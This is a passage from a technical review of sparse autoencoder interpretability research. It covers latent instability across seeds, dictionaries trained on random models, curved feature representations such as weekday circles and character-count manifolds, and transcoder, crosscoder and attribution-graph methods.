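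Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often a latent found by one SAE reappears in others. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on GPT-2's residual stream. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

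Unstable latents matter less for reconstruction than stable ones. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Removing four times as many unstable latents, to compensate for their lower firing rate, still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents, which means many unstable latents concern spelling rather than meaning.

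Two dictionaries can have no directions in common and still span the same subspace, the set of all vectors one can build from their directions. Suppose activations spread evenly over a plane. One SAE learns three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild any vector in the plane exactly, using at most two latents with positive strengths. But each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other set, a cosine of 0.5, so none of the latents match.

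Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where the main subspace occupied by unstable latents in one run also captured most of the structure of those in other runs. They then built synthetic data with 80 features in general positions and 20 crowded into a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

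The synthetic experiment shows that crowding can cause instability, but not how much of the instability in real models it explains. In GPT-2, the unstable latents occupy an effective 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. This is a much weaker constraint than being confined to a plane. The researchers say that some unstable latents may have other causes.

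Better training should make SAEs agree if they get stuck in local optima, but not if several sets of directions describe the activations equally well. In this experiment, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Real activations may not meet the conditions under which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* favours a single true dictionary.

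Training on fewer tokens also makes latents less reproducible, even when reconstructions already look good. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction often came close to the reference early on. But in a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents met Paulo and Belrose's test for a match at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

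A weaker kind of agreement appears sooner. At 5 million tokens, pairing latents by encoder and by decoder already gave the same partner for 67% of latents, although the partners' directions usually differed too much to count as a match. Some of this agreement may come from the starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights.

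Stability also doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were far more stable than TopK SAEs, with under 1% of latents unstable, but they reconstructed activations less accurately at similar sparsity. And since absorption lowers the training loss, the same error can appear with every seed. An "animal" latent that reappears in all 96 runs could still fail to fire on dogs.

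### SAEs on random models

Another way to test what interpretability scores mean is to apply an SAE to a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings, and others had random embeddings too. In a separate control, they used the trained model but gave every *occurrence* of a token a new random vector, so that even the token's identity was lost.

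A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions with fuzzing, which tests whether marked tokens are the ones that activate a latent. In the largest model, scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained model, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random scores was wider in small models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that scores could distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

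A network with random weights still preserves information about its input. If "Paris" always enters as the same vector, it leaves a recognisable trace in later layers, and an SAE can learn a latent for it. The description "fires on the word Paris" is then accurate, but the latent reflects the text and the tokeniser, because the model has learned nothing about Paris.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, while latents in the random copies stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The experiment shows that a high average interpretability score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found something the model learned, though it doesn't show that the latents of trained models are artefacts.

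Agreement between seeds is a better test than detection scores of whether a dictionary recovers the model's own features. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although the latents could still get high detection scores.

### Synthetic features and partly random dictionaries

On synthetic data, researchers know every feature and can count how many an SAE recovers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, used 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. These are the ideal settings, which nobody could know for a real model.

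In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. But TopK was one of the least stable designs on real activations, so a design's success on synthetic data may not carry over.

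The task is also hard. For 20 active features out of 3,200, the compressed-sensing expression k log(m/k) comes to about 100, which is the number of dimensions available. Real models may have dimensions to spare. Still, TopK's near-perfect score shows that recovery was possible in the simpler version, and the other designs' reconstruction scores did not indicate that they had failed.

The second half of the paper tests real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs and compared them with three versions in which part of the dictionary stayed random:

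- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions are random and never change. Only the encoder and the biases learn.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder rows are random, so each latent responds to a random projection of the activation. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction starts out random and can move, but its cosine with its starting position must stay at or above 0.8.

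In the main comparison, the baselines scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing with one latent (0.69 against 0.72). They scored slightly better on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72), which tests whether edits change one attribute and spare others. But the three baselines did not do equally well. The table gives results at an L0 of 160, except where a range also covers higher values.

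| Dictionary | Explained variance (JumpReLU) | RAVEL (BatchTopK) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |

The strongest baseline is the soft-frozen decoder, which is far from random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so a latent that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine close to zero. The truly frozen versions reconstructed activations much less accurately and did worse on RAVEL, so training clearly has an effect that these two tests can detect.

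Sparse probing looks weaker as a test of recovery, because BatchTopK with a frozen decoder scored 0.70 at an L0 of 225, the same as the fully trained SAE. With more than 70,000 latents, some latent is likely to track a common concept such as sentiment by chance. Interpretability scores are also easy to inflate, since about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 even with a random encoder.

The researchers devised the soft-frozen version because they noticed that an ordinary SAE's loss levels off early, while its directions are still close to their starting points. If this is common, it would help explain why SAEs trained from different seeds disagree, since each would mostly be adjusting its own random starting directions. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, and explicitly say the results are not a verdict against the method.

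### What the reconstruction leaves out

A complete dictionary would leave little unexplained, but Gao and colleagues had found that part of the reconstruction error, x − x̂, seemed not to shrink as dictionaries grew. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

They first tried to predict the error from the activation with a linear function. This should work if the SAE simply lacks a latent for some feature. In the dog example, a dictionary containing only "animal" would rebuild (1, 1) as (1, 0) and leave an error of (0, 1). That error is the projection of the activation onto the "dog" direction, which is a linear function of the activation.

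A linear function could typically predict about half of the error vector, though results varied considerably between dictionaries. The error's squared length was even more predictable, with 70% to 95% of the variation explained for most layers. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

The rest of the error, the nonlinear part, casts more doubt on whether training bigger dictionaries can achieve completeness. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, at a fixed sparsity, this part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, while the linear part shrank. When the researchers trained new SAEs on each part separately, the one trained on nonlinear error reconstructed its data less accurately and produced less interpretable latents. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn than the linear part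 does.

The nonlinear error still worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size. Some of it may come from the SAE's simple encoder, but replacing the encoder with a stronger search for the best latents reduced it only slightly. Predicting the error from SAE outputs at earlier layers reduced it more. The error could therefore include structure that the model computes from earlier features and that a sparse sum of directions describes badly. Engels and colleagues don't identify that structure, and their forecast for very large dictionaries depends on the trend continuing.

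### Useful without being unique

Real dictionaries fail all three requirements to some degree. Defenders of SAEs can reply that a description can be true without being unique. In the plane example, both sets of three directions describe every activation exactly, so it would be odd to call either false. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues' findings about their Arabic-script latent would still hold if training with another seed had split the script between two latents.

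Paulo and Belrose take this view and recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and pick the one that suits the task. For example, a broad "starts with L" latent may be best for one task, while separate latents for upper and lower case may be better for another.

This is a good defence of claims about particular latents. If steering with a latent makes a model flatter users, that result holds however many other dictionaries are possible. But some of the original hopes for SAEs depended on a complete list of features. Paulo and Belrose quote the aim of enumerating all of a model's features, which might have allowed developers to check that a model will never lie. Someone who searches an incomplete dictionary for deception and finds nothing has learned little,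 because the relevant latent could be missing, absorbed into narrower ones, or present only in a dictionary trained with another seed.

Researchers can reduce this risk by training several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. The method favours reproducible latents but may discard rare ones that matter.

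*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends comparing the directions of two matched latents and also checking whether ablating each one has the same effect on the output. So far, the evidence for this method comes from an image model, DINOv2.

For groups of unstable latents, the subspace may be a better unit than any direction within it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) predicts that changing the seed will affect agreement on individual directions more than agreement on the subspaces that contain them. If a model uses a whole plane to represent something, there may be no single correct choice of directions within that plane.

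## Are features always straight directions?

If a model represents something with a plane, the feature is the plane itself, not any single direction in it. The days of the week are the best-studied example.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, 51.4 degrees apart. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, days two apart −0.22, and days three apart −0.90.

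Neither coordinate is a feature by itself. The first is −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, so identifying the day requires both numbers.

The circle makes it easy to add days, because adding one day is a rotation by 51.4 degrees. Saturday is at 257.1 degrees. Adding three days gives 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of Tuesday. A rotation is a matrix multiplication, so the same matrix can add three days to any starting day. If the model stored days as numbers from 0 to 6 along a line, Saturday plus three would be 8, and the model would need another step to subtract 7.

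An SAE trained on these vectors can learn seven latents, one pointing at each day. Monday's vector has a dot product of 0.62 with Tuesday's direction, so any threshold between 0.62 and 1 keeps the neighbouring latents off. Each day then activates only its own latent, and the reconstruction is exact. The L1 penalty is 1 per day, whereas reconstructing Tuesday from latents along the two axes would give a penalty of about 1.4. This dictionary is perfect by the usual measures, and its latents are easy to label.

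But the latents' strengths no longer contain the order of the days. When the Tuesday latent fires alone, its strength doesn't show that Tuesday is next to Monday rather than Friday. Describing the addition with these latents would take 49 separate rules, one for each combination of starting day and number of days from one to seven. Only the angles between the latents' directions still reflect the order, so researchers have to compare the directions to find it.

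### Finding the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They first had to distinguish a multi-dimensional feature from several one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, as might be true of latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. Real activations rarely fit either case exactly, so the researchers score how close each feature is to being reducible.

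Their search had three steps:

1. Group an SAE's latents by the similarity of their directions.
2. Rebuild the model's activations using only one group at a time.
3. Plot the rebuilt activations along their main axes of variation, and score them for irreducibility.

In GPT-2, this method found circles for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century, each in the right order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of 1,000, respectively, on a combined score. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

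Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only 8 correctly, although it has the circle too.

In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation at the starting day's token to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector. In Mistral, they also tried a grid of positions on and off the circle, and the answer depended on the angle.

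These interventions used a circle located with labelled examples. At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane found through the SAE worked nearly as well as the plane fitted with labels. It also transferred better. Two layers earlier, it still changed answers strongly, while the plane fitted to layer 8 with labels had almost no effect.

The interventions are good evidence that later layers read the day from this plane, but they don't show that the model then rotates the day's representation within it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but doesn't compute with that circle. According to Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), that work found a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that operates on circular representations of *numbers*. Llama may therefore read the day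 from one circle and do the arithmetic on others.

### A ring or seven spokes?

A circle also contains the points between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday. This suggests that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and found the same kind of shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The researchers then steered the activation halfway towards the next day on prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

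Sentences that were uncertain between two days also didn't produce activations at angles between those days. For "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to one day's angle and moved towards the centre of the circle. When the researchers steered around the circle at an early layer, later activations changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

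This interpretation seems better for weekdays, though the steering evidence is less conclusive than the other evidence. It depends on the assumption that naturally occurring activations are less sensitive to small changes, and nobody fully understands why that happens. Weekdays are also discrete in ordinary language, so Gupta and colleagues leave open whether concepts such as colours would behave differently.

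If they are right, the seven latents in the worked example are a good list of the model's states, but the list omits how those states are arranged.

### Counting characters

A count is harder to divide into natural states. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, such as old emails and court rulings. The input contains tokens but not character positions, so to place a line break correctly, the model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the line width, and work out whether the next word fits.

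A successful linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is one-dimensional. A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, but when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Such a curve is a simple example of a manifold, a space in which a few coordinates specify each position. Here the count alone specifies the position, although the curve bends through six dimensions.

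The researchers checked that the model uses this subspace. Removing it had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced one count with another by changing an activation a to

a − μ_old + μ_new

where each μ is the average activation for that count. Making this change in the six dimensions alone was enough to alter where Claude broke the line.

Storing the count along a single direction would cause two problems. With 150 evenly spaced points on a line, either the largest counts need very long vectors or neighbouring counts are too close to tell apart. The model also compares the count with the line width, using a dot product in an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block). If both quantities were single numbers, the dot product would just multiply them, which would not measure how close the count is to the width. A count of 36 in a 40-character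 line gives 1,440 with 4 characters left, while a count of 40 in an 80-character line gives 3,200 with 40 left.

The same comparison works on a circle. Suppose each character is 2 degrees and the head rotates the count by 8 degrees, or four characters. The dot product is the cosine of the angle that remains between the count and the width. It is 1 when the count is 36 and the width is 40, and 0.31 when they are 40 and 80. Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do essentially this. The heads twist the curve for the count until it lines up with the curve for the width at a fixed offset, so the match is strongest when the line is nearly full.

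In one layer, the first such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the sum of three heads with different offsets distinguishes them. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. This boundary predicts real line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

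### What the latents showed and hid

Gurnee and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 10 million latents and found ten that respond to the character count. Each fires over a range of counts. For example, one fires from about 35 to 55 and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows. Usually two latents are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between them. The ten latents reconstruct the 150 average vectors well, though the reconstruction has slight kinks.

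The dictionary was essential to the discovery. The researchers had first tried probes and interventions without it and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the model represents line width separately from the current count. They learned this from a diagram of how the latents influence one another.

The latents were also hard to tell apart. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their differences became clear only through tests on synthetic text, not from reading the passages that activated them. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports a similar problem in open models, where automatically generated descriptions often miss a latent's role in counting.

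The twist is also hard to see in a list of latents, where it appears as a large table of how strongly each count latent interacts with each width latent. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of understanding many such pieces a "complexity tax". They consider the description in latents more complicated than necessary, though not false. They could replace it with a curve because they knew which quantity to plot, and they expect this to be much harder for concepts without an obvious number attached.

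### Looking for curves without knowing the concept

The interpretability company Goodfire has focused its work on curved structures. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) replace the weighted sum of directions with a sum of points on manifolds. An ordinary feature is then the special case in which the manifold is a ray.

They distinguish several ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

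- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and their strengths change smoothly along it.
- **Shattering.** Each latent fires on only a small part of the manifold, so the latents rarely fire together. The seven weekday latents are an example.
- **Dilution.** Many redundant latents fire at each point, some on narrow stretches and others on broad ones.

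On synthetic data, capture worked best when about four latents were active per input and got worse with fewer or more. In real models, Bhalla and colleagues mostly found dilution. They argue that dilution helps explain some of SAEs' known faults, since SAEs trained with different seeds can cover the same curve with different latents, and steering with one latent can push an activation off the curve.

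One method for finding groups of latents that belong together adapts the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets whose particles tend to align with or oppose one another. The method treats each latent as on or off and fits a number for every pair that measures how strongly the two latents fire together or exclude each other. Exclusion is informative because latents for different parts of one curve are seldom active at the same time. The method recovered the correct groups on synthetic data and found both known and new manifolds in a language model. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss such groups.

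Bhalla and colleagues consider this kind of search unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of things, but they know of no better option until new kinds of dictionary exist. Goodfire has since proposed one, called block-sparse featurizers. TechTalks' *Why Goodfire’s block-sparse featurizers are a breakthrough in AI interpretability* (2026) says they break activations down into multi-dimensional subspaces instead of single directions. In principle, one block could hold both coordinates of the weekday circle.

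A model can also be steered along a curve instead of a straight line. Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart on the circle of weekdays, so the midpoint of a straight line between them is 0.22 of the radius from the centre, far from any day. A path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the shape of the representation closely matches the shape of the resulting changes in behaviour. For weekdays, however, Gupta and colleagues found that behaviour changes smoothly only when steering is applied close to the model's output. At an early layer, the same path changes behaviour in steps.

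Bhalla and colleagues go further than the evidence when they describe manifolds as ubiquitous in language models. Their examples include age, temperature, colour and dates, which all have a natural order, and their template sentences varied little else. Engels and colleagues searched more broadly and were unsure why they hadn't found more interpretable multi-dimensional features. None of these experiments shows that models represent sycophancy or deception as curved features.

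### The J-space

Another Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, examines which parts of the residual stream a model can put into words. Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. To compute these directions for layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a small change to the activation h₍ℓ₎ would change the final activations at the same and later positions. They average this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J₍ℓ₎. Multiplying the model's output matrix by J₍ℓ₎ gives one row per token. Each row is the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

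There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions may span the whole residual stream. The researchers therefore define the J-space by sparsity, as the set of points that are sums of at most k token directions with positive weights, where k is usually no higher than 25.

The J-space is therefore a union of cones, one for each permitted combination of token directions. It is neither a single direction nor a subspace, since a subspace would contain the sum of any two of its points. Suppose there are three token directions at right angles and k is 2. The points (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are both in the J-space, but their sum, (1, 2, 1), requires all three directions, so it lies outside.

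In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 token directions are typically active at once. They account for less than 10% of the variance in activations, but they strongly affect what the model reports and some of its reasoning. For instance, when Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the "spider" direction becomes active. Swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

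The researchers also computed concept vectors without the lens and split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. They then used each part separately to swap one concept for another.

| What they swapped | New item among the top five answers when Claude names an item | New answer ranked first in two-step reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
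| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 6% to 15% of each vector's variance. When the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates fixed, the outside part's effect on reasoning fell from 28% to 6%, so most of that effect also passes through the J-space.

The researchers then returned to line breaks. While Claude was only continuing wrapped text, the character count was almost absent from the J-space, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties there didn't move the line break. When they asked Claude for the count, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. Claude therefore seems to have the count in two forms, one it uses automatically to break lines and one it uses to report the count.

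These results support the weak linear representation hypothesis, since straight directions work well for concepts that Claude can name. They are only weak evidence against curved features, because the lens can find only directions, and its basic form finds only those for single tokens. The results also don't show that everything outside the J-space is curved. Many of the SAE latents there concern syntax and other routine processing.

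### What the defenders concede

Defenders of linear representations can reply that a curve still lies in a linear subspace. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. They separate the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that every feature is one-dimensional and that an activation is a sparse sum of features, and they reject only the first. Their replacement is

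h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a weekday, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in the residual stream. If every list has one entry, this is the original formula.

Any set of points lies in some linear subspace, even if that subspace is the whole space. The reply is still informative because the subspaces in these examples are small, with two dimensions for the weekdays and six for the character count.

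Another reply is that latents can cover a curve well enough. Gurnee and colleagues found that crosscoders of different sizes learned character-count latents with very similar ranges, although some latents did split according to line width. This is evidence against some researchers' worry that larger dictionaries would keep cutting curves into smaller pieces. However, the result concerns one curve in one model, and Bhalla and colleagues found much less orderly coverage elsewhere. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026) still describes SAEs as useful for breaking down activations, provided that researchers keep their limits in mind.

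Both replies support the dictionary as a description of activations, but they require abandoning the idea that each latent is an atomic unit. The latent for 35 to 55 characters covers one segment of a longer curve, and the attention heads that detect the end of a line act on the whole curve. Even if every dictionary divided the curve the same way, counting latents would give ten features where the model has one variable.

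## Should the unit be a computation instead of an activation?

Whether Claude's character count is better described as ten latents or as one variable depends on what the model does with the count, so its activations alone aren't enough to decide.

### Structure in the data

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, turned this into a general objection. Activations are transformations of the input, so they contain regularities from the data, including ones the model doesn't use. A dictionary trained to describe activations concisely will pick up those too.

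In a hypothetical network that calculates postage, one layer holds two numbers for each parcel, its weight and its distance, and later layers compute 2 × weight + distance. If customers only send books at (1, 3), plants at (3, 3) and bicycles at (9, 2), an SAE with enough latents will learn one latent for each kind of item, because one active latent is sparser than separate latents for weight and distance. All three will be easy to label. Adding the bicycle latent's direction will also raise the price, as its label suggests.

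But the network has no representation of a bicycle. The formula explains why a new kind of parcel at (5, 4) gets the right price, 14, but a list of prices for books, plants and bicycles can't.

A model's activations may also contain structure that later layers never use. Suppose a layer approximates x² with a weighted sum of ten neurons. The next matrix uses only that sum, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neurons matters. The rest of the variation also depends on x, so a dictionary can fit it. Finding the useful direction requires looking at the next matrix. If a layer computes thousands of such functions with overlapping sets of neurons, many latents could look roughly interpretable without matching anything that later layers use.

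There is experimental support for this worry. Heap and colleagues found latents with good interpretability scores even in random transformers, which had learned nothing. They suggest that text is already sparse, because any one concept is rare in it, and that random layers may preserve this sparsity or add to it. Other kinds of data may behave differently. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs did considerably better on trained chess models than on random ones.

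Several commenters on the Apollo post replied that steering or ablation can check whether a model uses a latent. One of the Apollo researchers answered that such a test can't easily distinguish the model's own feature from a direction close to it, which is why the bicycle latent passes a steering test. Another commenter argued that latents are a translation into human concepts, and that knowing a model represents "red" and "square" is valuable even if the model combines them differently. That knowledge may be enough for monitoring a model on familiar inputs, but it isn't enough to predict the price of a new kind of parcel.

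The Apollo researchers accept that SAEs don't always merge features. If three colours and three shapes are present at once, a dictionary needs six separate latents or nine combined ones, so sparsity favours the separate ones. They argue that the model may use the combinations anyway, but accept that their examples are not conclusive.

### Transcoders

Even a perfect SAE wouldn't show how the previous block computed a latent or what the next block does with it.

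Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give an example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Suppose a latent for Polish surnames is active before an MLP block, and removing it on one sentence switches off a latent after the block. This doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the second latent, or whether every Polish surname would. The connection runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its strength varies with the input.

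They therefore trained dictionaries to imitate the block itself. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but its loss is

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

where x is the block's input, T(x) is the transcoder's output and the f's are the strengths of its latents. Instead of reproducing its own input, a transcoder learns to predict the block's output from it. The unit is therefore a small rule. The encoder row sets the condition under which the latent fires, and the decoder direction is what the block then adds to the residual stream.

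These rules chain together, because latent i contributes fᵢ × (vᵢ · wⱼ) directly to the raw evidence for a later latent j, where vᵢ is the decoder direction of i and wⱼ is the encoder row of j. If the dot product is 0.5 and fᵢ is 3, the contribution is 1.5. The dot product stays the same when fᵢ changes with the input, so researchers can read the connection from the weights without running any text. Using the weights in a similar way, Dunefsky and colleagues found that "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski" were among the tokens that contribute most to activating one latent in GPT-2 small, and concluded that the latent generally detects Polish surnames.

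On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders matched or beat SAEs at the same sparsity. The researchers also rated 50 latents of each kind from Pythia-410M blind and found clear patterns in 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents, a difference too small to mean much. But 16 of the readable SAE latents seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the readable transcoder latents.

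A transcoder is still a separate, wider network, which can match a block's outputs without working the same way. Its latents can also reflect the shape of the data instead of the block's computation. For example, if an MLP block only rotates a plane and the data lie on a curve in that plane, a transcoder can learn one latent for each segment of the curve, even though the block applies the same rotation to every point. When a reader raised this case with the Apollo researchers, they agreed that ordinary transcoders share the weakness. The sparsity penalty also encourages splitting and absorption, as it does in SAEs, and some transcoder latents are near copies of single neurons.

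### Crosscoders

The residual stream carries information forward, so separate SAEs tend to list the same feature again at every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). A crosscoder reads the activations of several layers and computes one shared list of strengths. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for each layer, so the reconstruction at layer ℓ is

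x̂₍ℓ₎ = b₍ℓ₎ + f₁v₁₍ℓ₎ + f₂v₂₍ℓ₎ + …

The unit is a feature that persists across layers, even if its direction changes between them. The length of a latent's direction at each layer shows where the feature appears and fades, which a direction at only one layer can't show.

The same design can compare two models, such as a base model and its chat-tuned version. A latent whose direction is close to zero in the base model may be something that fine-tuning added, or it may be an artefact. Minder, Dumas and colleagues reported in 2025 that the L1 penalty can shrink a shared latent's direction to zero in one model, so that an old concept looks new. BatchTopK crosscoders were much less prone to this.

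Crosscoders describe states but not the steps between them, so they explain less about computation than transcoders do. The rotated-curve example also applies to crosscoders.

### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic researchers combined transcoders with the idea of latents that span layers. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced which others on a single prompt. The researchers build it as follows:

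1. They train a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. They put the transcoder's outputs in place of the MLP outputs, which gives a replacement model. This is only a rough copy. In an 18-layer test model, the best version chose the same next token as the original about half the time.
3. For the prompt under study, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and token. These corrections are the error nodes. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values from the original run. The replacement now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
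4. They calculate the links. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one latent on another is its strength times a constant, much as in Dunefsky and colleagues' formula.
5. They prune the graph by tracing influence back from the output and dropping the nodes that matter least. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes while keeping about 80% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar latents by hand.
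6. They test the graph by changing latents in the *original* model and checking whether its output changes as predicted.

In one case, Claude received the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and finished the second line with "rabbit". The graph showed latents for the sound of "it" activating latents for "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. Those latents then influenced the last word and some of the words before it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents at the line break, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added latents for "green" instead, it wrote a line ending in "green".

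This is good evidence that Claude chose possible rhymes in advance. A single direction for "rabbit" could have shown that the word was represented early, but not what activated that direction or how it affected the rest of the line.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of the published cases are successes. Error nodes have no interpretation, so an explanation stops wherever one of them carries much of the influence. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graph can show what an attention head moved but not why it attended there. The nodes are latents, so one step in the model can still appear as dozens of narrow latents, as it did for curved features such as the character count.

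### Parameter decomposition

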